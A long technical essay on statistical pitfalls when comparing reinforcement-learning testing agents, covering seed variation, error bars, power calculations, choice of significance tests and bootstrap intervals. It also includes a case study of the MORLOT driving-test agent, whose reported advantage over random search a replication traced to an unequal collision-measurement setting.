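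Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how misleading this kind of test can be by comparing a neural network for labeling text with itself, changing only the random seed. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 networks, paired them up and tested each pair for a difference. Since both networks in a pair came from the same method, about 5 percent of the pairs should have differed significantly. The actual share was 11 to 34 percent, depending on the task. The tests correctly detected that one network was better than the other, but the difference came from the random seed, not the method.

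The effect is even stronger among the highway cars. The ten cars form 45 pairs, and in at least 32 of them the failure rates differ by about three standard errors or more, even allowing for rounding. A researcher who trained one car with this method and another with a supposed improvement that changed nothing would therefore usually find a significant difference. Longer test runs would make false claims about the method more common, because even smaller differences between cars would become significant.

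The trained car's advantage over the random car remains clear after the change in the unit of analysis. Their averages differ by 56 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference is around 40 standard errors.

### An example where the conclusion would fail

Suppose another research group trains ten front cars, with failure rates of 28, 31, 33, 34, 44, 45, 47, 50, 52 and 56 percent. The random car again averages 39 percent, with all ten of its batch averages between 38 and 40. Each average comes from ten test runs of 2,000 episodes.

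Every trained car is at least 5 points from the random car, and the test runs of a single car vary by only about 1 point, so each trained car's ten test runs will almost certainly all be above or all be below those of the random car. All ten Mann-Whitney tests will then give the minimum p-value of 10⁻⁵, six in favor of the trained car and four in favor of the random one. If the group had trained only the car that reached 56 percent, it could have published a tiny p-value and an Â12 of 1.00 in favor of its method.

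The trained cars average 42 percent, 3 points above the random car. Whether this counts as evidence for the method depends entirely on the unit of analysis:

| Unit of analysis | Values per tester | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 200,000 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| Test run | 100 | 0.015 |
| Training run (or batch, for the random car) | 10 | 0.48 |

The p-values for test runs and training runs come from Mann-Whitney tests with the same effect size, an Â12 of 0.60, and differ only because of the number of values assumed to be independent. The p-value of 0.48 is the right one for a claim about the method, since the next car trained this way could easily be worse than the random one.

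*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. The study trained models by reinforcement learning with two reward objectives and three seeds for each, then measured a "dependence gap" by comparing each model's behavior with its behavior in perturbed controls. Every run differed significantly from its own controls, so any one of them alone would have seemed to give a clear result. But for the objective that rewarded accuracy, the gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Their mean is 0.029 and their standard error 0.053, so the three runs together don't establish whether the effect is positive or negative.

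### Does a standard error below 5 percent mean stable training?

Doreste and colleagues call training stable if the standard error of the failure rate is below 5 percent, meaning 5 percentage points. Their standard error of 1.37 points is well below this limit. With ten training runs, however, the standard deviation could be almost 16 points and still meet the limit. If five of the ten trained cars had caused crashes in 56 percent of episodes and the other five in 84 percent, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the training would still count as stable.

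The limit also becomes easier to meet as the number of training runs grows, but a measure of stability shouldn't improve just because a researcher repeats the same unreliable training. With 102 runs, any set of failure rates would pass, even if half the cars always caused a crash and the other half never did.

The 5-point limit on the standard error is hardly a check for test runs of 2,000 episodes. Random variation between episodes is greatest at a failure rate of 50 percent, and even there the standard error after ten test runs is only 0.35 points. For this variation alone to produce a standard error of 5 points, each of the ten test runs would have to be as short as ten episodes.

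The researchers took the limit from *DeepCrime* (2021), a study of mutation testing, in which developers introduce faults into a program to see whether their tests detect them. *DeepCrime* generated 400 faulty versions of a neural network for each type of fault and checked that the standard error of the average detection score stayed below 5 percent. The standard error suited that purpose because it measures how precise an average is, but the standard deviation is the right measure of whether training produces similar cars each time.

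By that measure, the highway training was fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of about 4 points and a worst result of 90 percent. A 10-point gap between the best and worst car makes little difference to a comparison with a 39 percent baseline, but it could easily decide a comparison between two trained testers.

### Choosing the error bar

A chart of the highway results could show the trained cars' average of 95 percent with any of four error bars:

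| Error bar | Size (points) | Range (percent) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across training runs | ±4.3 | 90.7 to 99.3 | How much trained cars differ from each other |
| Standard error across training runs | ±1.4 | 93.6 to 96.4 | Precision of the method's average |
| 95 percent confidence interval across training runs | ±3.1 | 91.9 to 98.1 | Plausible values of the method's average |
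| Average standard error across test runs | ±0.13 | 94.9 to 95.1 | Precision of one car's measured failure rate |

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes the spread of the data, from the standard error, which describes the precision of the mean. An engineer who plans to train a single testing agent needs the standard deviation, because it indicates how far that agent may fall from the average, while someone choosing between two training methods needs a confidence interval.

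A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true average in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. For large samples, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. With only ten runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain, so Krishnamachari instead uses 2.262, a value from Student's t distribution. On the highway, the interval extends 2.262 × 1.37, or 3.1 points, on either side of the mean. The calculation assumes roughly normal data, but the cars fall into two clusters, so the exact limits are not very reliable.

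Bars of one standard error are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on the number of runs. They form a 68 percent confidence interval in large samples but only a 58 percent interval with three values, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*. They can also fail to overlap when the difference isn't significant, because bars of similar length stop overlapping once the means are about two standard errors apart. A rule of thumb in *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* is that two independent means with similar standard errors and at least ten values each differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart.

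Many readers don't notice when a chart's error bars are unlabeled. Only a handful of the students in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* noticed. In the highway example, an unlabeled bar could be 0.13 points long or more than 30 times that, at 4.3 points, depending on what it represents. A caption such as "mean and 95 percent confidence interval, ten training runs" would prevent the confusion.

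### Ten front cars, one rear car

None of these error bars covers variation between systems under test, because all ten front cars trained and competed against the same rear car. That car was the best of ten the researchers had trained. When following the rule-based driver, eight of those ten rear cars had a failure rate of 0.00 to two decimals, one had 0.01 and one had 0.09.

Choosing the best car makes sense for a company that wants to deploy it, but chance still affects the result. Reimers and Gurevych also compared the best of 50 networks with the best of another 50 from the same method, choosing each by its score on separate data. Between 9 and 29 percent of these comparisons still showed a significant difference. On the highway, eight rear cars that looked equally safe behind an orderly driver may have reacted very differently to an erratic one. The random car's 39 percent was therefore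 also measured with only one rear car, and another might have crashed in 10 or 70 percent of episodes.

The nine unused rear cars could have helped to answer this. The researchers could have trained one front car against each of the ten rear cars with the same number of training runs, ten. If they had then subtracted the random car's failure rate from the trained car's for each rear car, the standard error of those ten differences would have covered variation in both the training and the system under test. The sample would have included the rear car with a 9 percent failure rate, so the result would describe rear cars trained this way in general. To make a claim about the best of ten, a researcher would have to repeat the procedure several times, including the selection.

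## A simulated running robot: variation between seeds and the number of runs needed

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for running forward. Researchers use it to compare learning algorithms, including the kinds that train testing agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained it ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much the robot's behavior can change in one update. They changed only the seed between runs. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group, the two averages looked like the results of different algorithms.

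*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported similar splits for TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Papers at the time typically used five runs. Henderson and colleagues listed the run counts of seven papers, two of which had reported only their best runs, in one case the top two or three.

### Was the test itself sound?

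For the two groups of five, Henderson and colleagues reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The t-value is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. These two numbers can't come from a single test, because with five runs per group, a t of −9.09 gives a p-value between 0.00002 and 0.0008, depending on how similar the two groups' spreads are. The researchers describe the values as an average over all of training, so they probably ran a test at each point of the learning curves and averaged the t-values and p-values separately.

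The averaged p-value is still usable, because doubling the average of several p-values gives a valid p-value even if the tests depend on each other. Here that is 0.0032. The average is also low enough that p can have been above 0.05 at no more than about 3 percent of the points. But a run that is ahead halfway through training often stays ahead, so these points are not independent confirmations, and the experiment still has only ten observations.

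A more serious problem is that, as with a t-test on the highway data, such a small p-value relies on assuming a normal distribution, which ten runs can't confirm. The lowest p-value the exact Mann-Whitney test could give is 0.0079, and only if one group contained the five best runs. The paper's supplement describes the split as random, and only 1 in 126 random splits would put those five runs in the same group.

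The experiment shows that five runs of an algorithm can look different from five more runs of the same algorithm, which is all that Henderson and colleagues claimed. It doesn't show how often this happens. Even a perfect test finds a significant difference between two groups of runs from the same algorithm one time in 20.

### How often identical algorithms look different

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also compared an algorithm with itself. They trained DDPG on HalfCheetah in two groups of five runs and got a p-value of 0.031. To estimate the false positive rate, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one version of DDPG and tested them against each other, with group sizes from 2 to 21.

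With five runs per group, Welch's t-test gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5 percent of the time, and a test based on bootstrap intervals gave them about 10 percent of the time. *GEP-PG* (2018), which used 20 seeds per algorithm, found that two groups of 20 runs of the same algorithm differed significantly in 0 to 5 percent of cases, depending on the test and the measure.

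So Welch's test came close to its nominal error rate even with five runs. The significance threshold fixes the false positive rate of a valid test, so adding runs makes the spurious differences smaller but not rarer. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1,000 points, the averages of two identical groups of five typically differ by about 630 points, and those of two groups of 20 by about 320. More runs also make it easier to detect a real difference.

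### How a seed changes training

The seed sets the network's starting weights, the exploratory actions the agent tries and often the starting positions of its episodes. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from data that its own behavior produces, so an early difference can grow. A robot that happens to find a usable gait early will spend the rest of training refining it, while another may spend that time practicing a worse one.

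Very little randomness can start this process. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated two sources of randomness in language models with 300 million parameters, training five models for each condition. The final loss, which measures prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the training data varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources contributed independently, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Five models give only a rough standard deviation, but the pattern agrees with earlier findings that any small disturbance produces most of the variation.

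Differences between seeds can shrink as well as grow during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions quickly became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply and slowly converged again, though those of the smaller models never fully reconverged.

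Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained an Atari-playing agent 100 times and repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. The scores of runs with the same seed were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors don't always carry out a calculation the same way. Even a repeatable run would show only how the algorithm performs with that seed.

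The code can affect the score more than the seed does. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size, five runs each. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. A researcher who rewrites a competing tester instead of using its original code may therefore be measuring the quality of the rewrite.

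### A power calculation

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the groups vary equally. For groups with averages x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and n runs each, it calculates:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

Colas and colleagues used the simulated robot in a 2018 paper to plan a comparison of two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and one that adds it to the network's parameters. In a pilot study with five runs of each version, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference of 1,382 points was not significant (p = 0.1). The researchers wanted to know how likely five runs were to miss a real difference of that size.

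- The standard error of the difference is √((1,341² + 990²)/5), or 745 points.
- A true difference of 1,382 points would therefore give a t-value of about 1.85 on average.
- A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a t-value of at least 1.88.

The expected t-value is just below the required value, so the test would miss the difference about half the time (51 percent, as Colas and colleagues calculated). With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 527, the expected t-value rises to 2.62 and the chance of missing the difference drops to 19 percent, which meets the usual target of 20 percent.

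This calculation assumes a one-sided test, whereas the pilot's p-value of 0.1 is two-sided. For a two-sided test, which Arcuri and Briand recommend, the chance of missing the difference is about 68 percent with five runs and 31 percent with ten, and meeting the target takes about 13 runs per version. Colas and colleagues then ran each version ten times and found a larger difference, 1,633 points. They reported a p-value of 0.0037, but their published averages and standard deviations give about 0.011, which is also significant.

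A difference measured in a pilot of five runs may be much larger than the true one, so it is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The pilot may also underestimate the standard deviation. In an example from the 2018 paper, a researcher who underestimates it by 40 percent plans 7 runs per group instead of 17, and then has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, which is more than most researchers can do for a whole study.

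### Comparing with a random baseline takes fewer runs

For a two-sided test with 80 percent power, a simple formula gives roughly the number of runs needed per group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²)/gap²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. On the highway, the trained front cars had a standard deviation of 4.3 points between training runs. With that spread, detecting a 3-point gap between two training methods would take about 33 training runs per method, or 34 with a more exact calculation.

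The random car, which needs no training, varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between batches. Detecting a 3-point gap between a trained tester and this baseline would therefore take only about 19 training runs. The actual gap was 56 points, so three training runs would have been enough for a Welch's t-test to give a p-value of about 0.002.

The Mann-Whitney test needs more runs than that. The table lists the smallest Vargha-Delaney effect size (Â12) that gives a p-value below 0.05 in a two-sided exact test without ties. The last column gives the equivalent difference between averages, assuming normal distributions with equal spreads.

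| Runs per group | Pairs the better tester must win | Smallest significant Â12 | Equivalent gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | none | none |
| 5 | 23 of 25 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 77 of 100 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 273 of 400 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 583 of 900 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

These are the smallest observed values that count as significant. If the true effect equals one of these values, roughly half of studies will not find a significant difference. Any significant result from five runs has an Â12 of at least 0.92, so significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the effect.

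### Which test to use

Arcuri and Briand prefer the Mann-Whitney test for randomized algorithms because it makes no assumption about the shape of the data. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues instead recommend Welch's t-test, with a stricter significance threshold such as 0.01 when in doubt. They compared six tests in simulations, drawing samples from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions and from 192 real HalfCheetah runs for each of the algorithms SAC and TD3. They measured false positives by giving both groups the same average or median and counting significant results, and measured power by shifting one group.

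When the distributions are normal and have equal spreads, the choice of test makes little difference with ten or more runs. The table gives the probability of detecting a real difference, first with Welch's test and then with the Mann-Whitney test.

| Runs per group | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 and 0 | 0.12 and 0 | 0.37 and 0 |
| 5 | 0.09 and 0.07 | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.77 and 0.68 |
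| 10 | 0.19 and 0.17 | 0.55 and 0.51 | 0.99 and 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.34 and 0.32 | 0.86 and 0.86 | not listed |
| 50 | 0.69 and 0.68 | not listed | not listed |
| 100 | 0.94 and 0.93 | not listed | not listed |

The Mann-Whitney test can be much more powerful than Welch's test when the data are skewed. For two skewed distributions half a standard deviation apart, it detected the difference 80 percent of the time with 30 runs, compared with 54 percent for Welch's test. Welch's test did better when the distributions had two peaks and unequal spreads.

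The Mann-Whitney test detects whether one group's results tend to be higher than the other's, which can happen even when their medians are equal. The main argument against the test is that it gave far too many false positives when Colas and colleagues compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, and that adding runs made this worse. But they had set only the medians equal, so these results are errors only for someone who wants to compare medians.

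The comparison on real data is also less favorable to Welch's test than the guide concludes. According to its text, telling SAC from TD3 takes 10 to 15 runs with tests of averages and 15 to 20 with tests of medians. But the table behind these figures lists a power of 0.196 for the Mann-Whitney test with three runs per group, which is impossible, and zero for the ordinary t-test, so the column labels are almost certainly swapped. With the labels corrected, the Mann-Whitney test needed 10 to 15 runs and Welch's test 15 to 20.

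A similar problem affects the guide's warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs. A permutation test relabels the results, as the exact Mann-Whitney test does, but compares averages instead of ranks. With two runs per group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, yet the guide's tables show significant results about 30 percent of the time or more. The code probably miscounted ties.

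### When only one tester varies much

The Mann-Whitney test handles unequal spreads poorly, and comparisons between trained and random testers often have them. Suppose the random baseline has a failure rate of 39 percent in every test run, and each training run is equally likely to produce an agent above or below 39 percent. Neither tester tends to do better, so any significant result is a false positive. Each trained result is either above or below all the random results, so with ten runs per group, the test is significant whenever at least eight trained agents fall on the same side. This happens 11 percent of the time, more than twice the intended false positive rate. With 20 runs per group, the false positive rate is still 12 percent. Colas and colleagues also found rates above 10 percent when comparing two-peaked distributions, one with twice the spread of the other.

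The Brunner-Munzel test corrects this. It uses the same pairwise wins as the Mann-Whitney test, but its null hypothesis is only that each tester is equally likely to win, not that the two distributions are identical. It also estimates the variation separately for each group. In the coin-toss example, it rejects the null hypothesis only when at least nine of ten agents fall on the same side, which happens 2 percent of the time. With 20 runs, its false positive rate is 4 percent. Several statisticians recommend it as the default replacement for the Mann-Whitney test. When two groups don't overlap at all, as on the highway, its estimate of the variation is zero, so the usual formula divides by zero. An exact Mann-Whitney or permutation test still works in that case.

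Welch's test handles unequal spreads by lowering the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information the data provide about the variation. An ordinary t-test on ten trained and ten random results has 18 degrees of freedom. For the highway data, Welch's test has about 9, because nearly all the variation comes from the ten trained cars. This raises the t-value needed for significance from 2.10 to 2.25.

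Welch's test suits a claim about average failure rates, and the Brunner-Munzel test suits a claim about which tester usually does better. Colas and colleagues also recommend plotting every learning curve when there are fewer than ten runs. The plots can reveal clusters that no test would show.

### Bootstrap intervals and results from several tasks

A tester that works against one system may fail against another, so researchers often combine results from several tasks. Agarwal and colleagues studied this problem on 26 Atari games, with scores scaled so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They ran each algorithm 100 times per game, while most earlier papers had used three or five runs, and then drew smaller samples to see how much published results could have varied. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate the usual summary, the median score across games, with reasonable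 precision.

They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all games and runs. With 26 games and ten runs each, that means dropping the 65 lowest and 65 highest scores and averaging the other 130. A few extreme scores can't dominate this average, and it varies less than the median.

The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of results, which can be a mistake in safety testing. If one testing agent finds failures in two of ten training runs and another finds none, both have an interquartile mean of zero, although an engineer would prefer the first. The lowest quarter matters too, because it contains the runs in which training went wrong.

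Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, where "stratified" means that runs are drawn separately for each game. A program draws ten runs at random from each game's ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean over all games. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The method worked well with about ten runs per game, because the 26 games together supplied 260 scores.

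For a single task, the bootstrap needs many more runs. With three results, 1 in 27 bootstrap samples consists entirely of the lowest one. That is 3.7 percent, more than the 2.5 percent a 95 percent interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. If the underlying distribution is symmetric, all three results fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the "95 percent" interval contains the true average only 75 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that single-game intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50.

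Agarwal and colleagues also report the probability of improvement, which is Â12 calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, many algorithms that researchers had presented as improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent probability of beating the earlier method. Averaging can hide a failure on one task. If a testing agent has an Â12 of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 against the random baseline on three systems, its probability of improvement is 0.7, even though it usually loses to the baseline on the third.

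They avoid significance tests because readers tend to take a nonsignificant result as proof of no difference. In their data, the advantage of the algorithm SPR over the algorithm DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became clear with more. An interval for the difference would have shown how large the advantage might be and how uncertain it was.

Reporting an interval does not correct for an unfair comparison. The published results for CURL, another Atari algorithm, used its best score from ten evaluations during training, which made it look better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL. A testing agent has the same advantage if researchers keep its best saved version but measure the random baseline only once.

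### Seed variation in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models often use three training runs, probably because each run is expensive. The variation between seeds differs so much from study to study that three runs can be plenty or far too few.

*MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to do machine learning work, using three seeds for each of two reinforcement learning methods. The standard deviations across seeds were only 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, the new method succeeded 48, 47 and 49 percent of the time, and the simpler one 44, 42 and 43 percent. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.004, while the Mann-Whitney test gives 0.10, although every run of the new method beat every run of the other.

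All six runs started from the same partly trained model and differed only in the order of the tasks and the model's sampled attempts. The highway front cars also all started as copies of the rear car. Separate starting points might have produced more variation, so the small standard deviations measure variation from only the last stage of training.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI coding agents improve a small language model, again with three training seeds. Most standard deviations across seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. In that case, the models averaged 63.9 percent on programming tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 47 to 81. Another coding agent's models averaged 70.5 percent. The 6.6-point difference is not statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.24 from Welch's test.

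In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing the seed affected the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or training method. The study estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Both figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. The same three seeds hardly affected other measures. All of the models' reasoning was in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. A pilot study therefore has to measure the outcome the main study will report.

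With a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula above gives 16 runs per method for a 5-point gap, 44 for a 3-point gap and 99 for a 2-point gap. Few research groups could train a large model that many times, so small improvements measured over three runs are hard to believe unless the study shows that its results vary little between seeds.

Some researchers have adopted the methods of Agarwal and colleagues. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means, stratified bootstrap intervals and probabilities of improvement alongside the usual averages and standard deviations. These statistics make the variation easier to see, but they can't make up for having too few runs.

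One training run is enough for some claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for the speed of a trained system if the researchers repeat the measurement, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that training is stable. In safety testing, a single trained agent can prove that a failure exists, because an engineer can replay the episode, but it can't show that another training run would find a failure.

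## MORLOT: an advantage over random testing that a replication did not find

A comparison can be wrong even with enough runs and a suitable statistical test if it measures the two testers differently. This happened with MORLOT, a testing agent that Ul Haq, Shin and Briand introduced in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022). They tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car using a camera and a laser scanner. It was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the leaderboard of CARLA, a realistic driving simulator.

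MORLOT searches for ways to make TransFuser violate six requirements: stay in lane, hit no other vehicle, hit no pedestrian, hit no fixed object such as a sign, reach the destination in time and obey traffic lights. At each simulation step, it chooses one of 17 actions. Most are small changes, such as speeding up the car in front, turning its wheels, thickening the fog or redirecting a pedestrian.

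### Six tables of learned values

MORLOT learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for every state of the simulation and a column for every action. Each entry estimates the future reward from taking that action in that state. After each action, the program updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions available in that state. Ul Haq and colleagues set α to 0.01, so each visit moves an entry 1 percent of the way toward the new estimate. They set γ to 0.9, so a reward counts 10 percent less for each step of delay.

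MORLOT uses one table per requirement. For five of the requirements, the reward rises as a violation gets closer and jumps to 1,000,000 when it occurs. For traffic lights, there is no reward until a violation. At each step, MORLOT consults the table for whichever requirement had the highest reward at the previous step, among those it has not yet violated. The share of random actions falls from 100 to 10 percent over the first 48 minutes of a run.

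### The original result

The researchers ran MORLOT and random search ten times each, for four hours, on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each run's score was the share of the six requirements violated at least once. Much of this design was sound, because MORLOT learned during the four hours, so its training counted toward its test budget, and each of the ten results came from a separate training run.

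| Road | Requirements violated per run, MORLOT | Requirements violated per run, random | Mann-Whitney p-value | Â12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Left turn | 2.9 | 1.7 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Right turn | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.94 |

The averages in the table come from adding up the published number of runs that violated each requirement. Two requirements account for 30 of MORLOT's 42 extra violations over the 30 runs. MORLOT made TransFuser hit another vehicle in 22 runs and break a traffic light rule in 8. Random search and two evolutionary search methods, MOSA and FITEST, never caused either violation. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could steer the car in front well enough to cause such violations.

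### One setting decided what counted as a collision

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published code, running each tester 20 times on each road. Two of the team, Biagiola and Tonella, also worked on the highway study. The team found a setting named "RL" in the code that the instructions did not mention at first.

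With the setting on, the program keeps each reading from the collision and lane sensors for only one step. MORLOT checks the readings at every step, but random search checks them only when an episode ends, so in practice it depended on a second rule based on the distances between objects. That rule is much stricter because it requires a distance of zero between the centers of the boxes around two objects, while the sensors register a collision as soon as the boxes touch. In most collisions, the distance came close to zero without reaching it.

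The setting was on by default, and random search needed it off. The replication ran random search both ways and counted the average number of violations per run:

| Road | MORLOT | Random, sensors | Random, distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Changing the setting eliminated the gap on the straight road and reduced it by 91 percent on the left turn and 97 percent on the right turn. On the left turn, random search averaged 9.2 vehicle collisions per run when counting by the sensors and none when counting by the distances.

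The results for MORLOT and for random search with distances matched the original ones, which is strong evidence that the original study measured random search by the stricter rule. The replication did not rerun MOSA or FITEST, but they also had no vehicle collisions in the original study, so the setting may have affected them too.

### Clues outside the p-value

The original p-values were calculated correctly, and the two sets of results did differ. But a Mann-Whitney test cannot show whether the testers or the measurement method caused the difference. In the replication, changing only the setting made random search's results differ significantly on all three roads, with p-values below 0.0001.

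The raw results did contain clues. Random search hit a pedestrian in 16 of its 30 original runs but never hit a vehicle, although a car was driving directly in front. MORLOT was also ahead at every measurement, starting with the one at 20 minutes. If the share of random actions fell steadily, as it did in the replication, about 81 percent of MORLOT's actions in the first 20 minutes were random and its tables were still nearly empty, so learning could hardly have put it ahead by then.

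One safeguard is to record the episodes of both testers and run the same violation check on all of them. Another is to switch off MORLOT's learning so that it picks every action at random. Its results should then match those of the random baseline. A few such runs would probably have exposed the problem, because the two ways of measuring differed so much.

### Why MORLOT did not learn

A table of learned values helps only if the same states come up again. The original paper describes rounding speeds and accelerations and dividing the road into a grid, but according to the replication, the code joined the continuous values of all 19 state variables into one long label. The number of rows grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so nearly every state was new and MORLOT had no learned values for it.

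Rounding might not have been enough. The weather, fog and light settings alone allow 41 × 41 × 61, or about 102,500, combinations. A four-hour run has at most about 120,000 steps, because simulations average five minutes and have at most 2,500 steps each.

MORLOT also pursued a goal it could hardly reach. Once it had caused the easier violations, such as hitting the car in front and the pedestrian, it usually spent the rest of its time trying to make TransFuser hit the fixed objects. Their average reward was 6.8, compared with 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for missing the destination. But the objects stood too far from the road, and no tester in either study ever made TransFuser hit one.

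In a later experiment, Giamattei and colleagues gave Q-learning a single, reachable goal. The agent still chose all 17 actions about equally often and caused no more collisions than random search. These results show that the agent was in effect acting at random, which is better evidence that the table was useless than a high p-value would be.

### A deep Q-network does better on two roads and worse on the third

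The researchers then replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), the method used for the highway cars, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Its only goal was to make TransFuser hit the car in front. They ran it 20 times on each road, for four hours each time, and the random baseline used the sensors.

On the straight road and the right turn, the DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random search (p = 0.0040 and 0.0029). On the left turn it caused fewer (p = 0.0018).

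Random search averaged about one collision per run on the straight road, less than one on the right turn and eleven on the left turn. TransFuser tends to crash when the car in front stops partly in its lane. On the left turn, an obstacle stands straight ahead of the starting point. Only 4 of the 17 actions control the car in front, and their effects tend to cancel out when they are chosen at random, so that car drives almost straight into the obstacle and blocks the lane.

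The DQN learned to steer closer to TransFuser, which raised its reward but rarely caused a crash on the left turn. A crash earned 1,000,000, but with γ at 0.9, a crash n steps ahead is worth only 1,000,000 × 0.9ⁿ. A steady 12 per step for staying close, about the average in MORLOT's runs, is worth 120 when discounted the same way. A crash more than about 86 steps ahead is therefore worth less than staying close. On the other two roads, steering closer also drove the car into obstacles, so the same behavior earned both rewards.

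Most of the crashes found by either tester happen because TransFuser does not avoid a stopped car that partly blocks its lane. Eleven collisions in a run therefore do not represent eleven separate faults, and an engineer would learn most from the first collision.

### Comparing three testers at once

With three testers, there are three pairs to compare. The replication first used a Friedman test, which checks whether any tester differs from the others, and then Dunn's test to find which pairs differ.

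The Friedman test is for matched blocks, for example 20 traffic scenarios that every tester faces. It ranks the testers within each block. For n blocks and k testers with average ranks R̄ⱼ, the statistic is:

χ² = (12n/(k(k + 1))) × Σ(R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

Suppose random search with distances comes last in all 20 blocks, and MORLOT and random search with sensors each come first in ten. The average ranks are then 1, 2.5 and 2.5, where 3 is best, the statistic is 30 and the p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The published p-values for the share of requirements violated are of similar size, between 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. They show only that at least one tester differs from the others, and here that was the one with the faulty measurement.

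The Friedman test's matched blocks don't suit these data. Nothing in the design links MORLOT's seventh run to the seventh run of random search, so the blocks depend on the arbitrary order of the runs. Blocking them this way doesn't cause extra false positives, because equally good testers are equally likely to finish in any order within a block, but it wastes information. The Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results together, is the usual choice for independent runs. With three testers, the Friedman test needs about a third more runs to reach the same power.

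The loss may have mattered in one comparison, of how quickly the testers caused collisions on the straight road. The Friedman test gave p = 0.11, while an analysis of variance, which compares the averages of independent groups, gives p = 0.017 when calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Part of this difference may come from comparing averages instead of ranks.

Dunn's test assumes independent groups and is designed to follow a Kruskal-Wallis test, as Dinno (2015), in *Nonparametric Pairwise Multiple Comparisons in Independent Groups Using Dunn's Test*, explains. It keeps the ranks from the joint ranking and compares the average ranks of groups A and B. Without ties, the formula is:

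z = (R̄_A − R̄_B)/√((N(N + 1)/12) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

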